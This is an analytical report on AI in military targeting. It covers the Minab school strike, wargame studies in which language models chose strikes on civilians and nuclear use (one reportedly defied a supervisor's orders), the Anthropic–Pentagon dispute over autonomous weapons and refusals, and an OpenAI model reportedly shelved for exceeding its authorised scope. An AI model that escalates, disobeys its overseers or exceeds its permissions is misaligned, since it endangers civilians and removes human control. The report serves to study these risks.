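Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March, from the preliminary findings, that the strike broke the laws of war and was not "a blameless mistake". Sarah Yager, its Washington director, said the United States clearly had not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Her argument does not depend on whether AI was involved, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether its description comes from a clerk, a database or a chatbot. The 2019 note supports her argument because it shows that a person looking at the site could see the change.

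### No evidence of a language model's part

No public evidence shows that Claude, Grok or any other language model helped select the school. The officials' complaint about the AI in Maven could refer to software that ranks targets or recognises images, the language model, or the whole system. The former official who spoke to the Post warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

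Such evidence could exist but be secret. Planners may have asked Claude about the site, and Claude may have described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But that answer would have matched the database, so it would not have been a hallucination. Claude would have hallucinated if it had invented the military use or misreported a file that correctly described a school. Nothing suggests that it did either, and the wrong database entry is enough to explain the strike.

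Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have blurred this distinction. After CNN's story about the Chinese ship, they asked for inspectors general to investigate both that episode and Minab. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to spurious outputs from targeting platforms "based on outdated input data or outright hallucination". An inquiry should treat the two episodes separately because they have different remedies. The ship report appears to have contained a conclusion that its sources did not support, whereas in Minab the source itself was wrong.

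Another senator, by contrast, understated the evidence of AI's role. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes her as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting during the war, although she wanted to know for certain. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, had said in March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools in the strikes.

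If no language model was involved, the Minab strike shows that outdated data and haste can kill more than 150 people without any hallucination. It then gives no evidence of how often these models invent facts. As in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, even a model that never invented anything would have repeated the error in the database.

A language model might also have helped to save the school. With access to both the target database and the system that held the analyst's note, it could have found the contradiction and shown it to a reviewer. Palantir has since built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but one unnamed source's account doesn't show how well the functions work. Buyers would need to know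 how many bad targets the functions miss, how many good ones they flag by mistake, and whether commanders can dismiss these alerts as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones.

### The hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses including Klasing of Amnesty International USA raised the argument about speed at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission is a body of the House of Representatives that examines human rights but cannot pass or amend bills. The witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Military Times reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

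Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post in March that the biggest challenge was feeding current and accurate data into the model. He also said that faster targeting needs checks to catch mistakes before they hurt civilians.

The Minab strike partly supports the critics, because people approved the target and their approval did not protect the school. But whether humans can check targets at the current pace depends on staffing and priorities. A few dozen people could have given every target on the first day a half-hour review. The Pentagon chose to use the time Maven saved to attack more targets sooner, rather than use some of it to check them.

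Defending the Pentagon's use of AI, Cooper says that people will always make the final decisions, and that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, so that American leaders can decide before the enemy reacts. Stanley says that the tools make decisions better as well as faster. He spoke of the troops' "insatiable appetite" for Maven, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use had risen by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Heavy use shows that staff find the software convenient, but not that it improves their decisions, and the Pentagon has not published error rates from before and after it adopted Maven.

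The argument from speed is strong for some targets. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and if it fires first, it may kill people. Two of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together were reducing Iran's ability to strike back.

The argument for speed is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. The planners wanted to hit many sites at once, before Iran could respond, but they did not have to choose those sites quickly. They could have rechecked fixed sites in the weeks before the war and left out any they had not finished checking. That would have meant a shorter target list on the first day or a later start to the war, whose date the United States and Israel chose themselves.

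## Simulated crises in which language models chose the action

People chose the targets in the Iran campaign, and outsiders can't tell how much a language model shaped their list. Researchers have instead invented crises and let models decide what to do. In these simulations, models have bombed hospitals and used nuclear weapons. How much these results should worry a commander depends partly on each simulation's rules, because some rules reward the more violent choice.

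### How such a test is built

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. Like most of these tests, it uses a scenario, a menu of permitted actions, a severity score and repeated runs.

Their scenario had eight invented countries, each governed by a copy of the same language model. The simulation started either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions, besides messages, from a menu of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model then described the consequences. Afterwards the researchers scored the actions by severity.

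Researchers repeat such simulations because a language model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. A single run in which a model starts a war could be a fluke, but over 30 runs researchers can count how often it happens.

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, most of them even when the simulation began in peace. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent it. Newer models have since replaced the original five and most of the 12.

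### Only one of three faults is hallucination

Suppose a staff gives a model an accurate file on a blockaded port and asks what to do. If the model writes that the file mentions missiles in the port when the file doesn't, the model has hallucinated. Anyone can find the error by comparing the answer with the file.

Suppose two officers give the model the same file and ask the same question, and it recommends waiting to one and an air strike to the other. Every factual sentence in both answers may be true. The fault is inconsistency, which the staff will discover only by asking more than once.

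A model could also recommend attacking the hospital beside the port every time it is asked. That advice may be consistent and based on accurate facts, but it is unlawful. Other advice may be lawful but reckless. Neither a fact check nor a second query will reveal these problems, so someone who knows the law and the stakes has to judge the advice.

A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't make a model a sound adviser. Most of the simulations measure inconsistent, unlawful or reckless advice, and they provide little evidence of how often a model invents facts.

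### What three models chose to bomb

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to study which targets models choose. Six unnamed countries, again all governed by one model, fought an air war over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, including 15 strikes. Five strikes were on military targets, such as airbases, and five were on dual-use targets, such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

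Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, setting ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. He estimated the civilian deaths from an attack on each civilian and dual-use target by averaging the deaths in three real attacks from a conflict database. The estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Estimated deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Estimated deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
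|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the estimated deaths, averaged over civilian and dual-use strikes only, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall uses these estimates to compare models, not to forecast real casualties.

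The models avoided civilian targets to some extent. Six countries taking up to three actions a turn can take at most 252 actions in a run, so a program that used them all and picked at random from the menu would hit civilian targets about 42 times. Llama 3.1 did so three or four times, which is still far more than any military lawyer would accept.

The civilian strikes were also concentrated in certain runs. Gemini's 27 strikes all fell in five of its 30 runs, and Llama's 104 fell in 20. Both averaged slightly more than five strikes in each run that had any, so the models differed mainly in how often a run included civilian strikes. One possible reason for the clustering is that each turn's prompt summarised recent events, so an attack on a refugee camp became part of the story that the models continued.

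There were too few runs to confirm every difference between the models. Gemini chose significantly fewer civilian strikes than Llama, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region.

Estimated deaths may have risen because models become less careful as an exchange grows longer, or because they accept more harm when the simulated war gets worse, as human commanders might. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving a fresh copy of the model the situation from turn 12 and comparing its choice with the original model's.

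A limit on expected civilian deaths could have flagged every civilian strike in the simulation. Drinkall cites a reported American rule from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, under which strikes expected to kill about 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The lowest estimate for a civilian target on his menu is 64. But such a rule works only if the target is labelled correctly, and the database entry for the school in Minab described it as a military facility.

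### Newer models and the law of war

More recent models do better on legal questions, but their answers still need checking. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They measured how often the courses of action the models recommended complied with the legal constraints in the scenario.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Compressing the small models to save memory lowered their scores further, in one case from 31.0% to 7.5%. The small models' scores matter for units at the front, which may have no connection to a large model.

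The exact ranking at the top deserves some caution. Military law experts wrote the checklists, but three language models applied them and decided by majority vote. These were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were also tested and came first, second and fourth. They may have scored answers that resembled their own more highly, but the gap between large and small models is probably too wide for such a bias to explain.

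The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected, while the leading commercial models more often misjudged proportionality when balancing several tactical aims. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and direct attacks on civilians 19%.

A model's refusals were a poor sign of its legal judgement. The commercial models consistently refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Compliance was more common when a model named the relevant legal constraint, and Li and colleagues report that explicit reasoning reduced violations. Xu and colleagues' contrary result came from older models in a different kind of test, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps in general.

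### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so models could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one and informed only that model.

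| Model | Games at or above the tactical nuclear level | Games at or above the strategic threat level | Games that reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

*The wins exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself.*

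Payne writes that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons in the area of fighting. The figure may be too high because it counts every action at that level of the menu or above, and some of the higher options are only threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic nuclear threat because it would stay "below actual nuclear use".

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war, although Payne says in some footnotes that it did. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning and in another an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned both choices into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

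No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, because the side that took the harsher action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A country that held back while its rival escalated therefore lost territory automatically. GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without a deadline follow partly from this rule, so they are weak evidence that restraint fails in real crises.

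The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss, because the basic rules were the same in games with and without them. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Still, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it very cautious.

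### The same question, asked again

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) let five models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. When asked repeatedly about the same crisis, all five gave answers that differed far more than rewording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers varied less when the question was about a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable ways to respond.

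Newer models have the same fault. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times and shuffled the options. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the Pentagon. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

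All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25%. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

A model can be fairly consistent and still produce a figure like 43%. If it gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, it would give that answer five times in a row about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Two officers who each asked it once would get different advice about a quarter of the time, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

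A model can also seem reckless because its answers are inconsistent. DeepSeek chose nuclear options, mostly threats, in about a fifth of its escalation answers, but 78% of those nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. Taking the most common of several answers to the same prompt might remove some of the nuclear ones, but it would not help with a model that consistently gives bad advice. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

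The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and the models sometimes cited them, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Such differences could be useful to a staff that uses a model to play the enemy in a wargame, provided they match what the enemy would do.

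Jensen and colleagues' models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, a much lower rate than Payne found, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. The rates are not directly comparable because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The rules that rewarded escalation and the threats included in Payne's figure could explain much of the remaining difference.

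### Fiction, menus and missing humans

Sceptics can object that the models may treat these crises as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences, but named the countries after colours. Payne's leaders were called "President Alpha" and "Premier Beta". A model trained on thrillers and Cold War strategy may continue a familiar kind of story. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same background, so the Cold War setting did not dictate the outcome. That is a fair answer about the setting, but the models could still have been treating the crises as fiction and writing different stories.

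Even if this objection is right, the models' behavior is still a concern for military planners, who spend much of their time on hypothetical wars. If models are more reckless in situations they treat as fiction, their advice on contingency plans may be reckless too. A model may also have no way to tell an exercise file from a real one.

The results also depend on the menu of actions and the wording. Drinkall concedes that a menu in which 15 of the 30 actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression. Jensen and colleagues checked their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, where they proposed conditional cooperation instead. The menu therefore suited the escalation questions fairly well but the arms control questions poorly.

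In the same study, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2 points. It had no significant effect on five of the eight models. This sensitivity to wording makes any single percentage less trustworthy. It also matters in practice, because officers will word their questions differently, and some will write that the nation's survival is at stake.

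The most important objection to these simulations is that no armed force is known to let a language model order an attack. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The simulations leave out the lawyers, commanders and politicians who would stand between a model's suggestion and a strike, so the rates they produce can't predict what a real force would do.

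These simulations also rarely include people for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Payne summarises the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive, but their aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the players' actions. The studies by Drinkall, by Payne, and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players. Experts also disagree with each other, so nobody knows whether five officers would agree on more than 43% of the same questions.

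### When a staff asks for options

A model that gives staffs options is a more realistic case than a model in command. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project from 2025 in which Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building software to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. He also lists Defense Llama, a planning tool that Scale AI built on Meta's Llama 3. The tool is closely related to the model that hit civilian targets most often in his simulation, although its extra military training may have made it behave better or worse.

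A person using such tools still makes the decision, but the model helps write the list of choices. A staff that asks the model once sees only one of several answers it might have given. The staff could instead ask five or ten times, vary the wording and show the commander how the answers split. A split would suggest that the question is open, which a single confident recommendation would hide. Setting the temperature to zero would make the model repeat its answer to an identical question more reliably, but it would not improve the answer.

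The list may also leave out restraint, so a staff that asks for three ways to respond to an attack might get three levels of force. This isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Officers can ask for options that involve waiting, negotiating or giving something up, and check whether the advice changes when they remove a deadline from the question.

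Reviewers should find the most shocking recommendations the easiest to reject. Few officers would approve a strike on a place labelled as a refugee camp, however persuasive the model's argument. A strike on a power station is harder to judge, because the station can be a lawful target even if losing it would shut down a hospital. In Drinkall's simulation, every model chose dual-use strikes at least five times as often as strikes on civilian targets, and the rate of dual-use strikes barely differed between models. A good model is therefore most likely to mislead its users by recommending a plausible plan that causes too much harm.

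These simulations don't measure how often such a plan would survive review. Armed forces could find out by running the same kind of trial that would suit intelligence analysts, with military lawyers judging the final plans without knowing which staffs had used a model. If the staffs with a model produced more unlawful or reckless plans, the promise that a human decides would be much less reassuring. Fewer such plans, perhaps because the model had reminded staff of a legal limit, would be a good argument for using one.

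## Anthropic's refusal and what developers say about readiness

On 26 February 2026, two days before the bombing of Iran began, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's best AI systems were not reliable enough. A developer knows much more about how its own model fails than outsiders can learn from simulated crises. But Anthropic was in a contract dispute at the time, and it could not see what the military did with Claude.

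### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), ruled out two uses. He opposed mass surveillance of Americans mainly on grounds of law and democratic values. A more accurate model would not resolve that objection and could make the surveillance more intrusive. His objection to weapons that select and attack targets with no person in the loop was mostly about reliability.

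Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical. But he said the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today. He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon had not accepted.

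He expressed no such doubts about the military's existing uses of Claude, which included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

Amodei gave a little more detail in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a January email in which he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The court's account of the negotiations contains no error rate and no figure for how reliable Claude would have to become. It does give the general reason for concern, which is that a language model can act in ways its developers did not intend, and that the risk grows when it acts with little or no supervision.

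Amodei argued that a model like Claude should not pick a weapon's targets. Anthropic's claim does not extend to all autonomous weapons. The Patriot air defence system, for example, had an automatic mode long before ChatGPT existed.

### Missiles, lasers and drone swarms

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 then required a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

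SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises a March podcast in which Michael explained his reasons. He imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an incoming missile. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

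According to Michael, Anthropic offered an exception for the missile, and another when he raised a drone swarm. He decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. In a court declaration, he said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a limit, which would be absurd with a missile 90 seconds away. Anthropic disputes parts of his account, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

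The missile and the laser are good examples of why readiness depends on the task. Suppose a system estimates that an approaching object is a real threat with probability p. Letting a real threat through costs L lives, and shooting at something harmless costs W. Firing costs fewer lives on average than holding fire when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

p > W/(W + L)

If a drone could kill 20 soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill one person, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. For a strike on a house, if a missed fighter would go on to kill one person and a mistaken strike would kill ten civilians, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. These numbers are invented, and the law of war sets limits that the formula leaves out. But they show how a system could be reliable enough to guard the base while being far too unreliable to attack the house.

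A low threshold does not mean that a language model should do the job. Missile defence depends on radar and fast fire-control software, and a model that needs several seconds to compose an answer may add little. Mistaken shots can also do more harm than Michael's examples suggest. Patriot batteries were also defending troops when they shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. A swarm that hunts people on the ground would be harder still, since it might meet civilians or soldiers trying to surrender.

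Michael did not claim that Claude was ready for any of this. He said he needed a partner to work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". Anthropic had offered to do research on that problem, so their positions were closer than the public insults suggested. The two sides disagreed about whether the contract should permit autonomous use before the research had succeeded.

### A model that refuses to act

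After Amodei's statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before that week. Three appeals judges later wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the decision, in an order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

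Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under two different laws, with opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to block the designation under the other law, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

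The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products, and the BBC reported on 5 October that it had done so. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

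The September ruling bears on readiness because the judges treated Claude's restrictions as a source of unreliability. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Amodei had worried about the opposite failure, a weapon that attacks when it should not.

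The evidence that Claude would refuse was thin. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, mentions two incidents. Researchers at one agency had found that Claude would not answer their questions, and Anthropic had said that its terms ruled out a possible operation. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, its staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The monitoring software in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, could record risk scores but not block a request. On military operations, Lin found it undisputed that one Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

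Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has it, and that the model does not change by itself. The appeals majority reasoned that Anthropic would not need access, because it could train restrictions into Claude before delivery.

In the WARBENCH tests, commercial models refused scenarios from some wars but not from comparable ones, which an officer could not have predicted from the terms of use. Testing is the usual protection against this. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, it and its cloud providers try the model on prompts that imitate real tasks. Lin noted that the government's file did not explain why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

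The government could have replied that no test covers every situation, so a rare refusal might first appear in combat. That argument would also support Anthropic's caution, because tests with such gaps cannot guarantee that a model will hold fire when it should. Replacing Claude would not remove the problem, since the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

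### Who may accept the risk

The Pentagon's broader argument is about democracy. Trump wrote that the decision about how to fight belongs to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth rejected control by "unelected tech executives". The argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's management over its terms of use. A supplier that forbids one use today might forbid another during a war, and another supplier might set restrictions for worse reasons than Anthropic's.

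MeriTalk quotes a more practical version of the argument from Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying critical software while keeping control over lawful uses of it. This objection is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because an armed force cannot quickly replace a model that its staff use every day.

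Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Kelly Dunbar, a lawyer for Anthropic, argued that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, and if they were willing to sell, Anthropic's refusal would not give it much of a veto.

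The appeals majority sided with the Pentagon on who decides, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But the authority to accept a risk does not reduce it, so a model that misidentifies one target in 20 would still do so after a president lawfully fielded it. The "all lawful uses" clause also doesn't describe what a model can do well. It makes the Pentagon responsible for finding that out, so the clause's value depends on how thoroughly the Pentagon tests.

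### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, though some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work.

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that OpenAI would build technical safeguards. As he described them, the terms resemble what Anthropic had asked for. Altman's description and Michael's can both be accurate if the agreement bans only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid. In that case, a change in policy could weaken the protections, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on policy.

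In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The remark is weak evidence because OpenAI had just taken over his customer. But the safeguards raise a problem for the Pentagon. If they can block a military request, OpenAI's models might also fail to act when a commander needs them. Without that ability, the safeguards offer little protection beyond the contract.

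Google had already changed its published principles in February 2025, removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon has credited xAI's Grok with helping US forces strike Iran.

A company that accepts "all lawful uses" leaves the customer to judge whether its models are ready to run a weapon. The three companies' agreements therefore don't show that they think their models are ready, and aren't evidence against Anthropic's claim about reliability. The companies' own staff may also disagree with the terms. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

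OpenAI gave more useful evidence about readiness six months later, when it shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. An autonomous weapon must stay within such limits, because its commander authorises it to attack only certain kinds of target in a certain area for a certain time. A model that exceeds its permissions on a computer network might also do so when controlling a weapon.

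The comparison is limited because nobody has reported that OpenAI tested the model in a weapon, and the company shelved a general release, not a military one. The reports also don't specify how often the model exceeded its permissions. But the decision delayed a flagship product, which makes it more convincing than a general promise to be careful.

Terms of use also don't reliably predict what a model will do. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found that about half of the commercial models it tested would identify military targets as soon as they were asked (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*).

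### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also disputes Anthropic's position, but from the opposite direction to the Pentagon. She argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support if reviewers defer to it. The model makes the same mistakes in both roles, and a reviewer who approves everything won't stop them.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that human review changes the risk, because a false nomination kills nobody until a person accepts it. How much it changes the risk depends on how often reviewers accept false nominations. The table applies the rates at which people followed wrong advice in the automation bias experiments to the earlier hypothetical system, which makes 50 false nominations in 1,000.

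| Who reviews the 50 false nominations | Wrong advice followed | False targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fully autonomous weapon) | – | 50 |
| People who defer like the West Point cadets judging aircraft | 8.3% | 4 |
| People who defer like the civilians judging aircraft | 18.2% | 9 |
| People who defer like the chatbot users solving puzzles | 79.8% | 40 |

Nobody in these experiments reviewed a real target file, so the table gives only a range of possible outcomes. Khlaaf's comparison nearly holds if reviewers behave like the chatbot users, but fails by a wide margin if they behave like the cadets. When reviewers rely on the same data as the system, even careful ones cannot see the errors in it, which strengthens her case.

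Review makes each decision safer, but a reviewed system may still do more harm overall than an unreviewed one, because people regard it as safe and use it far more often. A reviewed system that lets through four false targets in every 1,000 would produce 52 over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign. An unreviewed weapon with the same model, sent against 100 targets, would attack about five false ones.

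The Pentagon could also use Khlaaf's argument to justify giving models more autonomy. If hurried reviewers add almost nothing and the Pentagon is still satisfied with a model's work on target lists, it could say that the model should be allowed to run a laser over a base, where mistakes would do less harm. Her argument shows that a person's formal approval is a poor way to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't establish which uses are acceptable.

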